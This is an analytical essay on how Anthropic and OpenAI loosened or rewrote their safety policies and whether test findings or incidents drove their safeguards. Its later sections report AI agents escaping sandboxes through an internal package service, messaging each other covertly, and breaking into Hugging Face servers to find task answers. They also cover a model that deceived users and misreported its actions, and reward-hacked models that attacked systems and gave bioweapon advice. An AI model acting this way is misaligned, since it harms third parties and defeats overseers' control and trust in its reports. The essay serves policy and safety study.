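Anthropic has loosened its rules several times since early 2025, and OpenAI gave itself a way to do the same. Neither company seems to have used a rule change to release a model without the new protections described so far. But Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before announcing that it had met the requirement, and in 2026 it dropped its promise to stop if future safeguards weren't ready.

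### A footnote changed eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard's footnote about employees who might steal the model's weights.

| Policy version | Insiders the standard covered | Insiders it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Most | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Staff with no access to systems that process the weights | Staff who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and anyone a state has compromised |

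The ASL-3 report that Anthropic published at the launch lists sophisticated and state-compromised insiders as out of scope, in line with the new footnote. Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision" in its version history.

The company argued that theft by staff adds little to the risks ASL-3 is meant to address. For biological weapons, it worried about many people getting an unguarded model, and thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The other ability that required ASL-3 security was automating junior research work, where the company worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

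Critics doubted that the change was minor. Outsiders can't tell how many employees have or can request access to "systems that process model weights", and the number might be a large share of the technical staff. Hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own staff may not be secure against organised criminals either. The timing also made some critics suspect that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard.

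The evidence neither proves nor refutes that suspicion. Anthropic gave reasons for the new scope in its changelog, but not for the date. Some of its controls, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, do work against the excluded group, so its actual security may have been better than the new footnote required. The argument about biological weapons is also fairly good, although a stolen model could spread far beyond the person who took it. Even so, Anthropic should expect people to trust its declaration less because it relaxed the standard just before declaring that it had met it.

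### Who is an insider?

The footnote caused a second dispute in November 2025, when Anthropic's models became available through Microsoft as well as Amazon and Google. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), pointed out that the standard still covered corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's weights were stored in the data centres of three very large companies, and an executive at any of them could give such a team physical access to the machines. If the team could then extract the weights, Anthropic was breaking its policy.

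Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, said the May footnote had already put this threat out of scope. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka thought almost nobody else would read it that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

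Habryka didn't consider the arrangement especially reckless, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year. More importantly, the dispute showed that six months after the change, informed readers still disagreed widely about whom the exclusion covered, and only Anthropic could settle the question.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer text in the next version, but also concluded that so much specific detail had probably been a mistake. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is less specific. It commits the company to "a number of noteworthy security controls" for models that could help novices make known weapons, but no longer lists which thieves those controls must stop. It mentions insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, only in its recommendations to the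 whole industry for much more powerful models.

### The promise to define the next level first

Another complaint concerned a commitment Anthropic made in 2023, in the first version of its policy, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what to look for next. On the day Opus 4 launched, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reported that the company was treating the model as ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4.

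An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise was more demanding because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was approaching those thresholds.

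Anthropic had dropped the promise openly, though not prominently, on 31 March 2025. In the changelog for version 2.1, it explained that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, so tying each set of tests to the level below added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the summary on its version-history page, Anthropic mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

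This change probably made no difference to the protections on Opus 4. The same update added the CBRN-4 threshold, which Anthropic tested Opus 4 against, so Anthropic had kept part of its 2023 promise. But a company that writes its tests before it sees a model's results can't adjust them to suit the model. Anthropic gave up some of that discipline seven weeks before it would have had to keep the promise.

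### A standard without a number

Anthropic's interpretation of a rule can also make it easier or harder to meet. In May 2025, Anthropic kept the wording of the requirement that ASL-3 protections be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but chose a "largely qualitative interpretation" of it, which required only significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon.

It gave two main reasons. Nobody has solid statistics on how often AI would help someone build such a weapon, so any numerical target would have been arbitrary. The standard also required the company to fix jailbreaks quickly, which would be pointless if the filters had to be perfect.

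Both reasons are sound, and Anthropic disclosed the stricter readings it had rejected. However, it is hard to say what result would have failed this test. Successful attackers in Anthropic's public challenge needed 50 hours on average, which the company counted as evidence of a significant obstacle, but the policy doesn't indicate whether ten hours would have been enough. A footnote to the standard says it deliberately sets no number of testing hours and no pass mark.

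### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI added its own exception to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that field. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

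The idea behind the clause is that a safeguard on one model prevents less harm if an attacker can use another. But each company could then use the least careful one as its excuse. OpenAI's last condition limits this, since a company that must stay safer than its rival can't lower its safeguards to the rival's level. Still, "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. It added protections for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, and announced no reduction. The clause may also be hard to use, because OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's model is at least High, and the developers with the weakest safeguards tend to publish the least testing.

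In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It was still using the High and Critical levels on 1 September, when it classified Astra as Critical. It began releasing the model two days later, despite its commitment to halt until it knew what safeguards would be adequate.

That sequence can be consistent with the rule, because OpenAI had spent most of August strengthening its protections and could argue that it already knew what was adequate when it made the finding. But OpenAI made both judgements itself and could choose when to make the finding. If a rule requires a company to stop only when a model "has reached" a level, and the company can prepare safeguards while the status is still "cannot rule out", it may never have to stop.

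### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Anthropic had previously described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under Version 2.1, for example, Anthropic had to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready. Version 3.0 contained no such general pledge.

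Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet happened.

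In a post about the change, Anthropic gave further reasons. It had expected the thresholds to show clearly when a danger had arrived, so that it could urge governments and rivals to act. Instead, models entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which the tests couldn't settle whether the danger had arrived. Anthropic also said that Washington had become less interested in regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

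Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

### How firm was the old pledge?

The pledge had been weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through earlier versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. In 2023, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures.

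The new policy mostly changed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future requirements and could relax them if rivals did less. Now it begins with modest requirements and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same decision, but under the old one Anthropic had to justify doing less.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk but justifies the release probably won't. They also feared that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new disclosures.

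They came to a more favourable view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have such serious consequences. They concluded that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one the company won't keep. That is persuasive if a pause was unlikely. But Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firm, and those people must now decide how much to trust its replacement.

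Another, less charitable possibility is that Anthropic dropped the rule because it saw that it would fail to meet it. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because ways to assess and reduce risk weren't keeping up with the models.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so the rewrite took nothing away from the filters already running. Beyond that, it promises mostly to explain itself:

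- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and safeguards. Anthropic grades its own progress, and the goals aren't binding.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, estimate the overall risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.
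- An outside expert must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it must at least match them before going ahead.

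Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or that would help to double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if better algorithms and more computing normally make models the equivalent of nine times larger each year, the doubled pace would make them the equivalent of about 81 times larger. The policy doesn't require a delay for models below that level, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

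The effect on safeguards is clearest at the CB-2 threshold, which covers novel biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models that reach this threshold well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. But it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply to a wider range of uses. This gap could soon matter, because Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was much less sure than before that its best model fell short of CB-2.

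Developers haven't always become less cautious after weakening their rules. Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although no threshold required it to.

### A threshold that disappeared

The rewrite also removed AI R&D-4, a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out its models had crossed. The threshold covered models able to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

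On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy merged AI R&D-4 into a much higher threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model wouldn't count if it greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed enough to keep overall progress steady.

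This change looks the most like rewriting a rule to avoid its consequences. The old policy treated a model as having crossed a threshold if Anthropic couldn't rule that out, so the company was close to having to make an affirmative case for every new model. But it had already volunteered to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6. The new Risk Reports cover much of the same material, though Anthropic is no longer required to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

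Later revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

### What the law adds

These companies can rewrite their own policies, and it is unclear whether anyone else can hold them to what they wrote. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois requires audits.

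| Law | Does it require a particular safeguard? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the safeguards must be adequate | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce their systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | No | Publish a framework, follow it and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | Create and publish a framework |
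| Illinois's audit requirement | No | Submit to an audit |

California's law makes a large developer liable to the state for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published framework. This part of the law covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. The developer still decides what goes into the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published reasons for its changes of May 2025 and February 2026, so a law of this kind would have done little to stop them.

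California's law may not apply to the disputed promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary. If the law covers only Anthropic's separate compliance document, the company could break a promise in the policy without breaking the law.

The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models, under Article 55 of the AI Act, to assess and mitigate systemic risks and provide adequate cybersecurity, whether or not they have promised to. Developers can show that they comply by using the EU's code of practice, under which they still write their own frameworks. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict the model's sale. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is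 higher.

A European regulator could in principle decide that a developer's filters are too weak, but a Californian prosecutor enforcing the company's own framework could not. The practical effect depends on whether the European Commission is willing to overrule a company on technical questions such as how many hours a filter should withstand attack.

Audits address a different weakness. Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it followed its rules. Anthropic already promises to commission a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not of whether the results were good. An auditor can check whether the board received a report or whether the filters were switched on, and checking the filters might have caught the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Compliance is much harder to check when the rule is a phrase such as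 "robust to persistent attempts" and the company decides what it means.

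## Did the findings cause the engineering work, or was it coming anyway?

Anthropic and OpenAI built most of their biological safeguards because they expected a worrying test result, and they did much of the work before they got one. The results had more influence on which models received the safeguards. In 2026, findings about hacking led to faster and larger changes. But that summer both companies were also responding to break-ins by their own models, which makes the causes harder to separate.

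To know whether a finding caused a safeguard, one would have to know what the developer would have done after a reassuring result. Nobody can observe that, but four kinds of indirect evidence help:

- Order in time: the work starts, or clearly speeds up, after the finding.
- Contrast: a similar model without the finding goes without the safeguard.
- Fit: the safeguard covers the danger that the tests found and little else.
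- Reversal: the developer relaxes the safeguard after concluding that the danger isn't there.

### The research came first

The results for Opus 4 can't have prompted Anthropic's classifier research, because Sharma and colleagues published it in January 2025, about four months before Opus 4 came out. They had built their prototypes from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic had run the first bounty on them in 2024. According to a footnote in the paper, the team did the work under the commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They expected their filters to reduce real-world danger "once these risks become substantial", so they evidently didn't think the risks were substantial yet.

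Earlier measurements contributed to that expectation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and after its launch Anthropic decided to protect its next top model regardless of that model's test results. So a test result from the previous model probably helped turn a research project into a product.

It is somewhat unfair to judge a policy like Anthropic's by whether the findings came before the safeguards. The company had promised to have protections in place before releasing a model that needed them. It couldn't have built a filter and more than 100 security controls in the few weeks between a test and a launch, so waiting for the finding would have delayed the model. A developer that takes its thresholds seriously will start early, and its safeguards will look as if they were coming anyway. OpenAI also started early, trying its biological filters on o3 before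 it classified any model as High.

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case in which the finding came first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was already requiring its new monitoring system for all training runs and evaluations in which its strongest models used tools. When it decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The date and narrow scope suggest that the finding caused the extension. But OpenAI was already building the monitoring system, and it says it had strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February.

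### Two models on the same day

The best comparison is between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day under the same policy. Anthropic had working filters that it could have put on both models, but it put them only on Opus 4, the one for which it couldn't rule out the danger.

This is decent evidence that Anthropic didn't put its filters on every new model, and that test results affected which models it protected. The evidence is limited because Anthropic had already promised the protections to its next most advanced model, which was Opus 4. Someone who knew only which model was bigger could have predicted which one would get the filters without reading the test results. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to leave the filters off the smaller model, since they cost money to run and blocked some harmless questions.

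If Opus 4 had done no better than its predecessor and still received ASL-3 safeguards, the test result clearly wouldn't have mattered. A worrying result for Sonnet 4, followed by Anthropic protecting that model, would have been clear evidence that results did matter. Anthropic later did protect its Sonnet models, but by then they were more capable and the filters cost much less, so that doesn't settle the question either.

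### Did the filters match the finding?

The filters released with Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, where the tests had raised concern. Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to other CBRN threats.

The research was broader than the filters Anthropic released. Sharma and colleagues gave their first group of testers ten questions from across the CBRN field, and the version they later made practical enough for everyday use focused on chemical weapons. Anthropic could therefore probably have covered chemistry at launch. It narrowed the filters between the research and the release, in the direction the test results would suggest.

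There were also reasons besides the test results to start with biology. A pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims, so a company that had never tested a model might have made the same choice. A narrow filter also wrongly flags fewer ordinary chemistry homework questions. The match between the test results and the safeguards shows that worry about biology shaped the product, but not how much of that worry came from the results.

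### Safeguards rarely come off

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said it might "remove or adjust" the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It seems never to have done so. Google kept its CBRN mitigations even after it concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level. If findings were the only reason developers kept safeguards, a reassuring finding should have led them to remove at least some of them.

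Developers probably keep these safeguards because newer models need the same filters and because removing one would be hard to defend if anything went wrong afterwards. These reasons explain little about why developers added the safeguards in the first place, but they suggest that a false alarm could lead to a more or less permanent restriction.

Developers loosen safeguards that annoy their customers. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for flaws because false alarms had caused problems, even though the findings about hacking hadn't become more reassuring. Developers also lift pauses once they have new controls, the only kind of reversal that happened repeatedly in 2026.

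### Promises, publicity and law

Anthropic's 2023 promise is the most obvious rival explanation, and the classifier paper cites the company's commitments. But the promise was conditional, and it required very little without a model near the threshold. A finding would also have had less influence without the promise, because a company with no written threshold can more easily decide that a bad result doesn't matter. For the biological safeguards, it makes more sense to treat the promise and the findings as parts of one cause than to ask which was responsible.

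Findings could also lead a developer to act without a prior commitment. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public although no threshold required it to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that Astra may have been the first model whose development a frontier company agreed to slow because of hacking concerns, and notes that Anthropic had that February rolled back its own commitment to pause. Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer.

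Publicity may have influenced what companies disclosed more than what they did. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training and testing after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some of those pauses were probably under way while the company was saying it had no need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to avoid a scandal and to avoid delaying their products.

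Law explains little of the work from 2025. The European Commission couldn't enforce its rules on these models until August 2026, although companies may have been preparing for laws they expected. Legal pressure on OpenAI grew later that year, and by the end of September Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

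Real incidents are the strongest alternative to test results as an explanation for the measures of summer 2026. The largest occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. This account follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The trouble began in May, during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. But the agents could download software through an internal package service. They found they could also leave files there, and used them to send one another messages. They then exploited the same service to fetch pages from the internet.

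The agents put so much load on the service that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and by 8 July they had a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of these, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that couldn't find an answer legitimately looked for it on other companies' computers. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed, and over the next few days the agents used these credentials to take over several of the company's servers.

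OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July. It could have noticed sooner, since one of its teams had seen message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May. The people who handled the July failure didn't know how significant these signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

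OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. When it later repeated the tasks with the instructions and software from its public product, the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors.

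This gap exists partly because of how the earlier findings had shaped the safeguards. OpenAI had tested what a malicious customer could do with a model, so it focused its best protections on customers. Internally, it monitored much of its training and most of its coding agents, but not these evaluations, where it had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

### What the break-in set in motion

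OpenAI first stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It allowed this again fairly quickly in a more limited form, then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Meanwhile, it moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends.

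OpenAI gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for this work, so outsiders can't always tell which one led to which part. But the first shutdown came immediately after the break-in, which OpenAI also gives as the reason for the two-week pause. The requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools came from the capability finding.

A second escape in September tested the new controls, and the monitoring seems to have worked much better than the staff's response. An OpenAI research model in training used a weakness in its network settings to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under OpenAI's August rules for serious cases, staff were supposed to pause the run within 30 minutes unless they could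 show that the alert was false.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

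### Anthropic moved engineers before its incidents

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open, though Claude had been told it had none. In one case, its fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and Claude's willingness to explain away evidence that the systems were real and to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

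Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed over the following month:

- It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own.
- It paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.
- It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, then alerts a person.
- It asked every outside organisation testing unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to verify its sandboxes, state the limits of each task in the prompt and monitor the model in real time.

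The same post describes a much bigger reallocation of staff, which began in early April, as Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo also report. That was almost four months before the July disclosures, so it was not a response to these incidents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched from training to help with safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

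Anthropic gives three reasons for the April effort. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, the company was using many more autonomous agents internally, and it was adding infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it. Only the first reason concerns what a new model could do. Gizmodo notes that the reassignment of staff began around the time Anthropic said it wouldn't release Mythos publicly, which makes it more likely that the model's hacking ability mattered. The effort is the best example of a capability finding, or at least an impression of capability, leading a developer to reassign many people. But it didn't cover third-party evaluations, where the July incidents happened.

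### A model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in alignment tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September.

According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived users more than its predecessor had, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Mint adds that the model was better at persisting with difficult tasks. So OpenAI had to choose between a model that gave up less often and one that stayed within its instructions.

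OpenAI cancelled a planned launch after a bad test result, which is about as close as the public record comes to showing that a test changed a decision. The result probably mattered more because OpenAI had just paused its training after the September escape and Sam Altman had recently endorsed a call for the industry to slow down. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released the same model with a warning.

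Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so the cancellation set the company back less than abandoning the whole project would have. OpenAI also plans to investigate the cause and use more reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. Unlike the findings about biology and hacking, this result led to more work on the model itself, because a filter for dangerous requests wouldn't help much with a model that misreports its own actions.

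### Which trigger moved the most?

| Trigger | Case | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ability | Anthropic before Opus 4 | Filters, monitoring and more than 100 security controls |
| Capability finding | Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 for this model but not for Sonnet 4 |
| Capability finding, growing use of agents and new infrastructure | Anthropic in April 2026 | About 150 engineers on new work, most new features on hold |
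| Capability finding | Astra (August 2026) | Monitoring of all tool use, stricter security, delays to parts of development and release |
| Incident | Hugging Face break-in | Two-week pause in some training, new sandboxes, wider monitoring |
| Incident | Anthropic's July disclosures | Pauses in testing and riskier training, new rules for outside testers |
| Incident | OpenAI's September escape | A halt of at most 11 days for its most capable models, then no internet access in training |
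| Alignment test | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled release, more training |

These effects can't be measured on a common scale, so any ranking is rough. Developers probably built the most safeguards in response to abilities they expected models to gain, because they had months or years to prepare. Incidents stopped work the fastest. They also revealed missing safeguards in places developers had thought less about, especially their own test environments. Capability findings had their largest effects in 2026, when a hacking test could show a working attack, whereas the biological findings had mostly led developers to switch on protections they had already prepared.

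Incidents in which safeguards failed also led developers to build new tests. Before the July events, Anthropic's checks on unreleased models hadn't shown that the models might behave this badly. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured hacking task with no legitimate solution, to see whether a model stops or looks elsewhere. OpenAI built a similar test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks.

### Signs of lasting demand

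Staff and recurring costs are better evidence that developers want safeguards in the long run than a two-week pause, which can end with little lasting change. The published figures on staff and costs are incomplete.

| Kind of evidence | Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff at Anthropic | 5.2% of employees in May 2025 | How many worked on filters and monitoring |
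| Reassigned staff at Anthropic | About 150 product engineers from April 2026 | How many stayed |
| Reassigned staff at OpenAI | No number in its August account | The size of the effort |
| Top bounty for a universal jailbreak at Anthropic | Up to $15,000 in 2024, about $25,000 by May 2025 | Total payments |
| Computing for OpenAI's internal monitoring | About 20% of the model computing it monitors | The cost in money |

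Neither company's August account gives a safeguards budget or a number of job openings, either of which would be more useful than most of these figures. Both accounts describe moving existing staff, which shows that the work was urgent but not that the companies created permanent jobs for it.

Anthropic had a Safeguards Research Team by January 2025, and its classifier paper lists more than 40 authors, though many may have contributed only briefly. The team's existence shows that demand for safeguards work began before any Anthropic model had triggered ASL-3.

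The top bounty rose by about two-thirds, though the two programmes had different rules. This could mean that Anthropic valued the reports more or that jailbreaks had become harder to find. Either way, twenty payments at the top rate would cost about $500,000, a small sum for a company of this size.

OpenAI's monitoring is a much bigger commitment, because the company pays for it every time it runs a monitored model. If OpenAI keeps paying, that will be better evidence of lasting demand than emergency reassignments are. The cost also gives the company a strong reason to find cheaper monitors, as Anthropic did with its biological filters.

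Some of the demand for this work comes from outside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards on several successive OpenAI models, which gives developers regular deadlines for repairs. Anthropic drew on a meeting of biosecurity experts organised by the Frontier Model Forum when working out which threats ASL-3 should cover, and it says it shares what it learns through the Forum. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. This would make it easier to compare companies' safeguards, which is nearly impossible now.

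### Filters, or safer models?

Most of the work that followed capability findings went into safeguards around the model, such as filters, account checks, monitoring and protection for its weights. This makes sense when the danger is a malicious user, because a company can add a filter much faster than it can learn to train a model that never gives dangerous help. But a filter doesn't change how the model behaves when the filter is off, as it was in the July tests.

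OpenAI also used new training methods to make Astra itself better at resisting jailbreaks. It introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and began building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from other agents.

An independent test gives some reason for caution about how well this has worked. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its limits. But Mint reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The tests differed, so both results may be right, but a developer that relied on only one would be misled.

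Anthropic studied one possible cause of the bad behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training by cheating. Staff deliberately trained a large model on 80 exercises that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found it possible to cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave nearly as badly.

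That experiment connects the two kinds of work more closely than the companies' policies do. A flaw in ordinary training made a model willing to help with the same danger that the biological filters are meant to stop. Fixing the training could therefore leave less for the filters to block. However, the simulations used another language model to imitate the outside world, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating explains every failure.

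Anthropic had been working on reward hacking since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It noticed that model's tendency to cheat only late in training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of the problem. In April it paused changes to its training exercises for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use. Anthropic took these measures because of how models behaved during training. None of them depended on a capability threshold, and all came before the July incidents.

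Other research on the models had less obvious triggers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists work from August 2025, three months after ASL-3 began, on filtering the data used in a model's initial training. Filtering might reduce what a model knows about weapons, and that reduction would still help if someone stole the weights. Anthropic has also tried using Claude to devise fixes for alignment failures. The early results were encouraging, but the failures were narrower than those in real products, and Anthropic hasn't tested whether the improvements last through a long period of further reinforcement learning.
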